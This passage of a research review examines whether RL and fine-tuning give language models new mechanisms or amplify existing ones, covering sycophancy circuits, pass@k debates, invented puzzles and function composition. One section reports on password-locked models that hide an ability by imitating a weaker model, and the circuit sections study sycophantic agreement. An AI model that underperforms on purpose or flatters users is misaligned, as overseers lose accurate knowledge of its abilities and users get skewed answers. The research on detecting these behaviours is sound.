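For example, if a cue adds 30 points before RL and 36 after it, and adds 34 when the earlier checkpoint uses the later one's attention patterns, then M is (34 − 30)/(36 − 30), or about 0.67. For cues that suggest an answer, the measured values of M were 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo 2 7B. RL therefore seems to strengthen the effect largely by changing where these layers attend.

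The researchers set rules for success beforehand and report that their results did not meet 13 of them. One rule required the six middle layers to move the behaviour more than twice as much as any control set of layers. Tulu failed this because some random control sets included layer 17, which contains an important head of the circuit, and those sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference. In a second round, the researchers excluded layer 17 from the controls, and each of the 40 new random sets moved less than 30%. This is reassuring, but they had noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they then used to test it.

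Another rule required a method that scales attention to the cue, instead of swapping whole patterns, to transfer at least 60% of the difference in all four cases. One case reached only 51%. The rules come from a project log with no outside timestamps, so readers have to trust the dates. Listing the failures along with the successes still makes the results easier to judge.

The swaps show how RL changed models that had already been through SFT and DPO, and do not test what the base model lacks. A separate experiment on base models in plain text gives evidence that the middle layers already mattered. As the researchers increased these layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal strength, the cue's effect rose from 5 to 23 points in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 2 it rose from 2 to 34 points and then dipped to 32, which broke another rule.

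A direct test of whether a mechanism is new would apply the same swap between a base model and its tuned version on plain text. If the tuned model's attention patterns made the base model behave much like the tuned one, training would mainly have changed which tokens the model attends to, and the base model's other weights could produce the behavior from those patterns.

### Which heads carry the opinion

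Some of the eight heads may be needed to answer any multiple-choice question. A base model must have a way to find the right option and output its letter, so it would be unsurprising if it shared those heads with a tuned model. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used an extra control to separate heads that retrieve answers from heads that carry the user's opinion. They swapped the letters attached to two options, with no opinion in the prompt. This changes the right letter, so the first kind of head should respond and the second should not.

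In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered both when the letters changed and when the user stated an opinion. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user stated an opinion, and ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. The circuit that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama includes heads from before layer 17 as well as later ones, so part of it may be used for answering questions in general.

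Most of the opinion heads also appeared outside multiple choice. When Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on trivia questions with free answers, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same. Gupta and colleagues report that the Llama 3.1 8B base and Instruct models share these opinion heads, and that post-training strengthens them. These shared heads are better evidence that a sycophancy mechanism existed before post-training than shared heads for choosing a letter would be.

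The shared heads don't cover every form of sycophancy. When the user only asks "Are you sure?" without naming another answer, just four of the ten strongest early heads are the same. The other heads seem to suppress the model's original answer. Finding the opinion heads in the base model would therefore not show whether it has the mechanism for giving in to doubt.

### Circuits that move during training

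Other evidence suggests that a circuit's heads can change even when the model learns nothing new. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, extracted circuits repeatedly while fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each connection, they measured how much intervening on it changed the model's output, and added up the absolute changes in these effects since the start of training.

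Circuits changed substantially, with attention components changing more than MLPs, even on tasks the model had already mastered, including some where it started at 100% accuracy. A head can therefore join a circuit for a task the model could already do, which weakens the case for treating a new head as evidence of a new ability.

Some of this movement may be measurement error. Absolute changes can't cancel, so small random errors in thousands of connections add up to a large total. Attention circuits also varied more between random samples of the same data, which alone would make them appear to move more. The distance between two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint would show how much to subtract.

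If the movement is real, checking only the base model head with the same layer and number as the one found after tuning could miss a mechanism that moved during training. Patching all the base model's heads on the same task, both singly and in groups, would be more likely to find it.

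## Problems solved only after reinforcement learning

Researchers can also look for new abilities without opening up the model. They let a base model attempt each problem many times and check whether its RL-trained version solves anything that the base model never does. The standard measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ per attempt:

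pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k mostly reflects whether the model can solve a problem at all. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@128 of 0.72 on that problem.

To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct:

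estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer out of ten and k = 5, half of the groups leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is either 1 or 0, so the curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

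### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared these curves before and after RL with automatically checked answers. For maths, they started from base models: Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned or distilled, so those results don't directly concern base models. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on the maths contests and 128 on most other maths benchmarks.

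The RL-trained models did better when the number of samples per problem, k, was small, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

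Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them. A model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k, so they think distillation does add new reasoning patterns. The results from the hybrid models suggest the same.

Their more detailed results are less uniform than this conclusion. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B before and after training with two RL algorithms, on held-out problems from Omni-MATH (a set of olympiad-level problems) and on MATH500:

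| Version | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On MATH500, all six algorithms they tried scored slightly above the base model at 256 samples. The clear loss came only with longer training.

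The way RL samples its training data may explain the loss. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight training answers has only about an 8% chance of containing a correct one, while 256 test attempts have a 92% chance. RL therefore rarely reinforces that solution, and training on other problems can make it rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports this pattern in a study of 3,000 prompts, with losses concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar effect in a toy model of reasoning but caution against applying it directly to large models.

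Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured the solutions' *perplexity* under the base model. Perplexity is low when the tokens of a text are, on average, fairly predictable to a model. The solutions had low perplexity, but the test covered only two problems, and the average can hide one decisive step. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of 0.1% under the base model raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, yet makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely.

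### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't always come from correct reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Correct guesses could inflate the base model's pass@k curve most at large k, where Yue and colleagues draw their main conclusion.

They removed AIME problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any working, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems, where the success rate was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the filtered AIME set, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. Most of its rare successes on AIME therefore seem to be real, but six problems is a very small sample.

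Judging whether reasoning is valid is also difficult. Yue and colleagues present an answer from the Qwen2.5-7B base model as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model gets the correct answer, 73. This is better than a guess because the method is right, but the arithmetic errors make the derivation invalid.

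The base model also backtracks in this answer without any steering. It twice rejects its result as impossible and starts again, without writing "wait" or "hmm".

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Pass@k* that guessing can produce a perfect pass@k. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1 at 8,192 samples. They propose reporting *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Across five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, the model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts before RL, and 34% after training with the best RL method. The shares solved in at least four-fifths of attempts were 1% and 23%.

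Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and at k = 128 half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.54%. Cover@τ removes most lucky guesses, but a higher Cover@τ score after RL shows only that the model has become more reliable, not that it has learned anything it previously lacked.

### Curves that do not cross

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with RL on six kinds of task. On AIME 2024, the pass@k curves for the 7-billion-parameter base and RL-trained models crossed at k = 64, much as Yue and colleagues had found. At 32 billion parameters, the RL-trained model stayed ahead throughout. Size alone can't explain this result, because Yue and colleagues had seen the base model overtake a different RL-trained model of the same size.

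The sampling settings may matter here. With *top-p* sampling, a model chooses each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Cheng and colleagues' standard setting was 0.7, whereas Yue and colleagues used 0.95. At 0.7, if one token has a probability of 75%, the model can't choose any other. A solution that needs an excluded token will then never appear, however many samples researchers take. Cheng and colleagues found that a higher top-p or a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, improved pass@k at large k. They advise caution in treating pass@k as a limit on what a model can do.

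Their strongest evidence of a new ability comes from zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. RL raised the whole curve for both model sizes. These puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining text than maths contests, so the models may have had more left to learn.

But some of this gain may come from formatting. Other RL-trained models built on the same base models scored about 1% or less, even with partial credit. Filling in the grid at random should score higher than that, so those models were probably not answering in the format the checker expected. If the base models had the same problem, adding an example of the format to the prompt would close part of the gap.

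Longer training might also take a model further. Cheng and colleagues cite ProRL, a method of prolonged RL, as evidence against Yue and colleagues, and so does *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL's gains beyond the starting model came in puzzles with letter shapes, on which the starting model had done poorly.

### From zero to every problem

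The most dramatic example comes from Sun and colleagues, who adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. A factory can remove the front square, route the robot according to that square's colour, or add a square at the back. The researchers invented a text syntax for these factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining.

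The experiments concentrated on a family of problems called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each. After RL on 742 other problems from the family, it solved all 100.

Ordinary RL failed at first because none of the 16 answers GRPO compared for each problem was correct, which left it nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore began with about 100 steps of partial credit, rewarding each program for the fraction of tests it passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions only slightly, to less than 1%. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, or roughly 346,000 sampled answers, and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

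The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this result is not about a base model. The Qwen3-4B base model might do worse, because it follows instructions less well. It might also do better, since Yue and colleagues found that post-training can make rare solutions rarer.

Partial credit helps only if the 16 programs pass different numbers of tests, so the starting model must have been writing some programs that partly worked. This doesn't imply that the model could nearly solve the problems, because a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct.

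One failed answer from the starting model is more revealing because it had the right idea. Asked to detect blue, red, red, red, the model proposed a *finite-state machine*, a program that keeps track of how much of the sequence it has matched. But its factory rejected the robot at the first mismatch instead of going back to continue the search, and the printed code omitted the node types that the syntax requires. The RL-trained model used the same design with the correct return routes. A machine that finds a sequence this way is a textbook construction, although Sun and colleagues describe the puzzles' strategies as unlike those of conventional programming.

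Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of problems, in which the factory must put a sequence at the front of the tape, the model never produced a complete solution during training.

### What zero successes prove

Wang and colleagues use a threshold of 128 failures in a row. With 95% confidence, this rules out only success rates above about 2.3% per attempt, because a model with that success rate would still fail all 128 attempts about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.023)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.05).

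Pooling the 100 problems gives 12,800 failures and a much smaller upper bound, about 0.023%, but this bound is on the average success rate. The average would be 0.023% if the model had a success rate of 2.3% on one problem and zero on the other 99. The bound also covers only these 100 problems. If 3% of all possible HAS problems were easy for the starting model, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

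To bring the bound for a single problem down to 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 failed attempts at it.

### Rare solutions made of common steps

As in the earlier example of a five-step problem, a model can have a success rate this low even if it often gets each step right. Suppose a factory must find a sequence of five squares. It needs five states, one for each number of squares matched so far, and each state needs a route for each of four colours, which makes 20 routes. If the model gets each route right 60% of the time, independently, it writes a perfect factory with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. At that rate, it would fail all 12,800 attempts about 63% of the time. If training raises the accuracy on each route to 99%, the success rate becomes 82%.

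Partial credit would work well here because each correct route can help a program pass more tests. RL could gradually improve the routes until complete solutions became common enough to reinforce. The sudden jump in complete solutions doesn't have to mean the model suddenly discovered something.

The failed answer described above suggests a different explanation, in which most steps are easy but one is very unlikely. If nine steps each succeed 95% of the time and the tenth succeeds 0.1% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 0.06% of the time. The starting model's unlikely step might be sending the robot back to an earlier state after a mismatch.

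Researchers could distinguish these cases by examining the 12,800 failed programs they already have. If each correct route appears in many of them, the model had the parts but rarely got them all right at once. If hardly any program returns to an earlier state, RL probably either taught the model this step or made a very rare idea common.

A more precise test would feed the RL-trained model's correct programs to the starting model and record the probability it assigns to each route, given the correct program so far. Unlike perplexity, this would show whether a particular step was the obstacle.

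### A new ability without a new mechanism

Even if the starting model couldn't solve any HAS problem, RL may not have built a new mechanism. The model might have combined parts it already had: a plan for a finite-state machine, the syntax rules, and a way to work out where to return after a mismatch. Controlled studies of how models combine skills test this possibility directly.

An experiment with easier puzzles fits this account. Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with training on related puzzle families. Training on recognising repeating patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, but training on comparing binary numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not. The pattern training seems to have either added a part that HAS needs or strengthened an existing one. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't examine the model's activations.

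Similar limits appeared when the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. After RL on separate skills, it solved 60–70% of certain new combinations of them, up from almost none. But it still solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different approach, such as simulating a ball on a perfectly repeating path.

Conversely, a base model and its RL-trained version might solve the same problem in different ways. The base model might succeed in one attempt out of 200 by trying small numbers until one fits, while the tuned model derives a formula. Their pass@1,024 would be nearly identical even if RL had created the circuit that derives the formula. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore evidence against new abilities on these problems but provide little evidence about new mechanisms.

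To test whether the base and fine-tuned models share a mechanism, researchers could collect correct solutions from both, sort them by method, and compare only those that use the same method. If patching activations between the models preserved the correct next step, the models would probably share the mechanism for that step. If the base model never used the fine-tuned model's method, reaching the same final answer would not be evidence of a shared mechanism.

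### Better prompts and better sampling

Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, because the models might learn from them. They note that the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers as a result. This choice is cautious for their conclusion, since better prompts would probably have helped the base models further, but it is a weakness in a claim that a model can't solve something. Sun and colleagues' prompt explained the Manufactoria syntax and included one trivial factory. They could also have included a correct factory for a different colour sequence. If the starting model then solved new HAS problems, it would already have had most of the parts, although it might have copied the return routes from the example.

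Researchers can also change how they sample, which adds no examples to learn from. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one:

new probability of answer x = p(x)^α / sum over all answers of p^α

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "Let" 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three answers. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "First" and always gives the same answer. With α = 2, sharpening the first token raises "Let" to 69%, while the power distribution raises "First" to 57% because it leads to the single most probable answer.

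Karan and Du report single-attempt results on par with RL, and sometimes better, without training or any outside check of the answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) makes the method more than ten times faster and also concludes that most of the abilities credited to RL were already in the base model.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) disputes the explanation, finding that the sampling methods don't converge to the power distribution and instead search for probable answers. Training models to match that distribution more closely produced modest gains that varied between models. Best-of-N, which generates several answers and selects one, did as well or better.

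This criticism weakens the idea that RL works by sharpening the base model's probabilities, but not the evidence that the base model could already produce good answers, because a search without training can only find answers among the base model's own outputs. However, these methods would be of little use for a problem like HAS if wrong programs are far more probable than correct ones, because favouring probable answers would make the correct ones even rarer.

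### Where the dispute stands

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, still call it an open debate whether post-training amplifies existing behaviour or adds new behaviour. The two sides disagree less about the results than this suggests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model but acknowledges that standard RL usually doesn't. Like Sun and colleagues, it attributes this to the lack of successful attempts on the hardest problems, and concludes that training needs some outside structure, such as easier problems first.

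The evidence suggests that whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems depends on the problems and the training. On familiar maths, short RL runs mostly make existing solutions more reliable, and long runs can make the model lose rare ones. With partial credit or a suitable sequence of easier problems, RL can raise a success rate from too low to detect to nearly 100%. This increase refutes the claim that RL can never teach a model to solve problems it previously failed in every attempt, but no experiment described here shows that a base model lacked the parts of the solution.

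Repeating the HAS experiment starting from the Qwen3-4B base model would be a better test. Before training, researchers would try worked examples from related families and tens of thousands of samples per problem, without top-p truncation. They would then check the failed programs for each necessary step. If one step never appeared before training but appeared reliably afterwards, they would know which part of the model's computation to look for in its activations.

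## Models whose pretraining is known

Qwen3's pretraining data are not public, so even a thorough search of the base model would leave open whether those data included part of a Manufactoria solution. Researchers can avoid this problem by pretraining a model on text they have generated or filtered. They then know whether the model could have learned an ability in pretraining, and can check whether a detection method gives the right answer.

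Researchers could estimate both error rates that Bayes' theorem needs by pretraining pairs of small models, one with and one without the texts that contain a given concept. Suppose they do this for 20 concepts and run the same search on every model. If the search finds 15 of the concepts in the models trained on them, its detection power is about 0.75. If it also wrongly finds 2 of the 20 in the models trained without them, its false-alarm rate is about 0.1. If the probability of absence starts at 0.3, a failed search would then raise it to only about 0.61.

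For a model like Gemma, researchers can estimate the test's power using concepts the model demonstrably has. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because it's difficult to name anything that a model trained on the web certainly lacks.

### Old abilities behind a thin change

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) published an early study of this kind, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They built some of their models with Tracr, a program that translates an algorithm directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. Each training text named a task and a letter, such as counting "a", then gave a string and the answer. They varied how often the letter to count was "b", from 0.1% of cases to 10% and 30%.

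They then fine-tuned the models to count only "b", and planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making every string contain exactly one more "b" than "a". A model that can count "a" can get these strings right by counting the a's and adding one. On a string with four a's and nine b's, the shortcut gives 5 instead of 9, so strings like this show which method the model learned.

Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Models that had counted it more often learned to count "b" properly if the shortcut failed on some fine-tuning examples.

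The models that used the shortcut kept their ability to count "a". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count "a" again and perform worse on the new task. A linear probe could also read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the small learned change a *wrapper*. Here the wrapper amounts to "add one", and the counting comes from pretraining. The model still couldn't count "b", but someone who saw only the rise in accuracy might have claimed that fine-tuning had created a mechanism for doing so.

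Further training quickly restored the models' ability to do the old task, counting "a". Models that had been trained more on "b" in pretraining counted "a" correctly again after 100 to 1,000 steps, and those trained little on "b" did so after about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining, but never "a", needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

Fine-tuning could change more than a wrapper when pretraining had included little of the skill. With the higher of two learning rates and an unreliable shortcut, even models that had rarely seen the "b" task learned it. In these models, the higher rate also made the count of "a" harder to recover with a probe. In the Tracr models, attention moved away from "a" only when the learning rate was high and the shortcut was absent. The finding that fine-tuning rarely alters old abilities therefore depends partly on how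 gentle the fine-tuning is. Since every model could already count "a", learning to count "b" may have required little more than attending to a different letter.

### A control that never saw a twist

The same paper includes a control that is known to lack something. Jain and colleagues pretrained small models on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. They pretrained the control on stories without twists. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists and had a classifier count them:

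| Share of stories with a twist | Before this training | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six models with suppressed twists | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| The two of these that started at 12% | 12% | 44%, 56% | 69%, 81% | 75%, 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps, the control is indistinguishable from the others except in how fast it learned, so the result of a long training run can't show whether the ability was there at the start. The control's starting value of 12% is also useful because it is the rate of twists this measurement gives for a model that was never trained on any.

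Nearly all of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on only about 16 stories. The gap between 31% and 56% would then be four stories. The training loss is better evidence, because in the models with suppressed twists it fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the comparison models never reached.

Researchers could test a novelty claim by training the base model briefly on examples of the behaviour and comparing its learning speed with that of a control model pretrained without anything similar. The control is needed as a baseline for judging whether the base model learns quickly.

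### How often elicitation misses

Light training can also fail to bring out an ability that is present. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured this with models that, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, these models imitated a much weaker model.

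In programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, but multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. A researcher with only a handful of examples would have found the hidden ability in programming and maths but badly underestimated it in multiple choice. On a task that involved explaining the error in a piece of code, no number of reference explanations recovered the full performance, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

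The quality of the examples mattered too. When the answers came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, performance stayed below the maximum no matter how many examples the researchers used. It still exceeded Llama 7B's own performance, and that improvement can't have come from copying the examples.

These figures measure only misses and, like those from *The Elicitation Game*, may not apply to base models.

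### Composing invented functions

In wrappers and locked abilities, fine-tuning added less than it seemed to. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked for a case in which RL adds a skill. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Pretraining could not have supplied the link between this name and this operation, just as it could not have supplied the link between a behaviour and an arbitrary trigger.

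The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a base model. In stage 1, the model solved single-function problems with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so that it learned what each function name meant. In stage 2, they used RL on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They trained on combinations of one group of functions and tested on combinations of the others.

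| Training in stage 2 | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%. On five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand. Yue and colleagues found the opposite on familiar maths, where the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

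After RL on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it could simply apply one function after another, it should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved fewer, so combining functions must take more than knowing each one. Khandelwal and Pavlick report a similar gap for two-step factual questions in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* Before stage 2, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the composition entirely. After RL on pairs, none did, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

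The learned skill also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL on string functions alone, accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, but a model without those basics failed completely.

### What is new in the composition experiment

The model could already carry out the string operations when given their definitions. It learned their new names through supervised fine-tuning, so composition is the remaining part that RL might have created.

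Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of code with nested function calls. Stage 1 then trained the model on 116,000 answers that each applied just one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL on pairs might have reversed this. To find out, researchers could give the original Llama model the function definitions and ask it to evaluate three nested functions. If it did well, RL would only have extended an existing ability to compose functions to new function names. If it failed as badly as the stage 1 model, Yuan and colleagues would have a much stronger case that RL taught the skill.

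Other experiments suggest that models learn composition during the fine-tuning that precedes RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL improved performance on chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if the earlier fine-tuning data included chains of two; having the individual skills was not enough. The paper describes this as in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that direct RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3%, while a supervised warm-up on compositions reached about 40% and RL then raised that to about 50%. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further and conclude that SFT installs the ability to compose and that RL maintains it without extending it to deeper compositions.

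Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement, since RL needs some successes to reinforce. On this view, RL worked in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues because the stage 1 model could already compose functions, though rarely. It solved about 5% of three-function problems.

Longer chains are also a narrow test of composition, because a model might only be learning to continue for more steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) sorts Countdown solutions by their structure. After RL, the models succeeded with structures they had not trained on, but remained weak on those nested entirely on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

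### Controlling everything the model has read

Yuan and colleagues controlled the functions but not Llama's pretraining, while Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

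On problems of this length, RL improved accuracy at the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems, RL raised that share by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the model had seen. The gains vanished when the training problems were much harder. The researchers argue that these results reconcile the two sides of the RL debate, since RL has little room to improve a model on familiar maths.

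They call these "true capability gains", but RL could produce the same pattern just by making each step more reliable, as it could with the Manufactoria puzzles.

A second experiment used problems in different settings, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools, and varied how often one setting appeared in pretraining. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but any problems in the other had only two operations. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, RL failed to extend the longer reasoning to that setting. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

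At 1%, the base model had the long chains of reasoning in one setting and the basic steps in the other, and RL connected them. A search of its pretraining data for long problems in the second setting would have found none, even though the model already had all the parts needed to solve them. At 0.1%, the search would have found relevant examples, but what the model had learned from them was evidently too little to be useful.

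Researchers who compare only the models before and after RL may also credit RL with an ability that midtraining helped produce. With total compute held fixed, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### Checkpoints and corpora

Few laboratories can retrain a large model to settle whether a mechanism is new. Open models such as Pythia and OLMo offer a cheaper alternative because their developers released intermediate checkpoints and pretraining data. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should make more use of these resources. They describe a finished model as a snapshot of a process and want interpretability researchers to study why a mechanism developed, as well as what it does.

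To check a novelty claim, researchers would run the same test on every checkpoint. They might patch a retry direction into Olmo 3 at points throughout pretraining, midtraining, SFT, DPO and RL, and measure how much more likely a retry becomes. A steady rise during pretraining would refute the claim. A jump during midtraining would suggest that the effect came from the worked solutions in that data. If the effect stayed at the level of random directions until SFT and then rose sharply, that would support the claim. Researchers have used OLMo checkpoints in a similar way to study how models detect concepts injected into their activations.

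A flat line in the early checkpoints means the search found no mechanism, which doesn't prove that none exists. A direction computed from the final model may fit earlier checkpoints badly, and recomputing it at each checkpoint reduces this problem. Researchers also need to track the mechanism rather than particular components. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that a circuit's overall algorithm stays consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the components that take part keep changing.

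Testing only the last base checkpoint may not be enough either. Some forms of learning from examples in the prompt appear early in training and later fade. If fine-tuning restored a mechanism that had faded, the mechanism would look new in a comparison with the last checkpoint alone.

Evidence from timing is more convincing when researchers change the timing themselves. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers shifted when a model developed internal representations of syntax, and confirmed that this development triggered a later improvement in grammar. In an equivalent experiment for post-training, researchers could add retry examples to one midtraining run and remove them from another, then see whether the retry mechanism appears earlier or later.

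Researchers can also search the pretraining corpus. Because the corpus is finite, they can establish beyond doubt that a particular string never occurs in it, but few novelty claims are about strings. A search for "func_16" might well return an unrelated function, and a search for "Wait" would miss retries phrased differently. Classifying passages by meaning would find more of the relevant ones, but it would still miss some and wrongly flag others.

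Finding examples also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from them. Biderman and colleagues point out that asking which examples caused a behaviour is ambiguous. It can mean asking what would happen if researchers reshuffled the data and trained again, or how much each example contributed in this particular run. The answers can differ because later data have more influence. Finding no examples is most informative for arbitrary associations, such as a made-up name for an operation, because a model can't work these out from related text.

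### Whether small models are a good guide

The thresholds in these experiments almost certainly don't carry over to large models. For the models with 100 million parameters, 0.1% of the pretraining data was too little. Large models are trained on much more text and learn from much smaller shares of it. Something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would occur about 59,000 times in Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion.

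The web data used to train large base models also probably covers skills related to any they lack, whereas a model trained only on generated word problems has no other source for a missing skill. Missing parts should therefore be rarer in large models, and if thin wrappers are common even in tiny models, they are probably common in large ones too. However, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned gently on tasks close to those of pretraining, so their result is a better guide to brief fine-tuning than to long RL runs or distillation from a much stronger model.

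The benefit of training on compositions seems to hold for larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) used RL to train models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked maths problems. The smallest model then solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. For the largest model, the figures were 78% and 58%. But these models could already solve many chains of three without training on pairs, so the result shows an improvement in reliability and doesn't test whether the base models lacked the mechanism.

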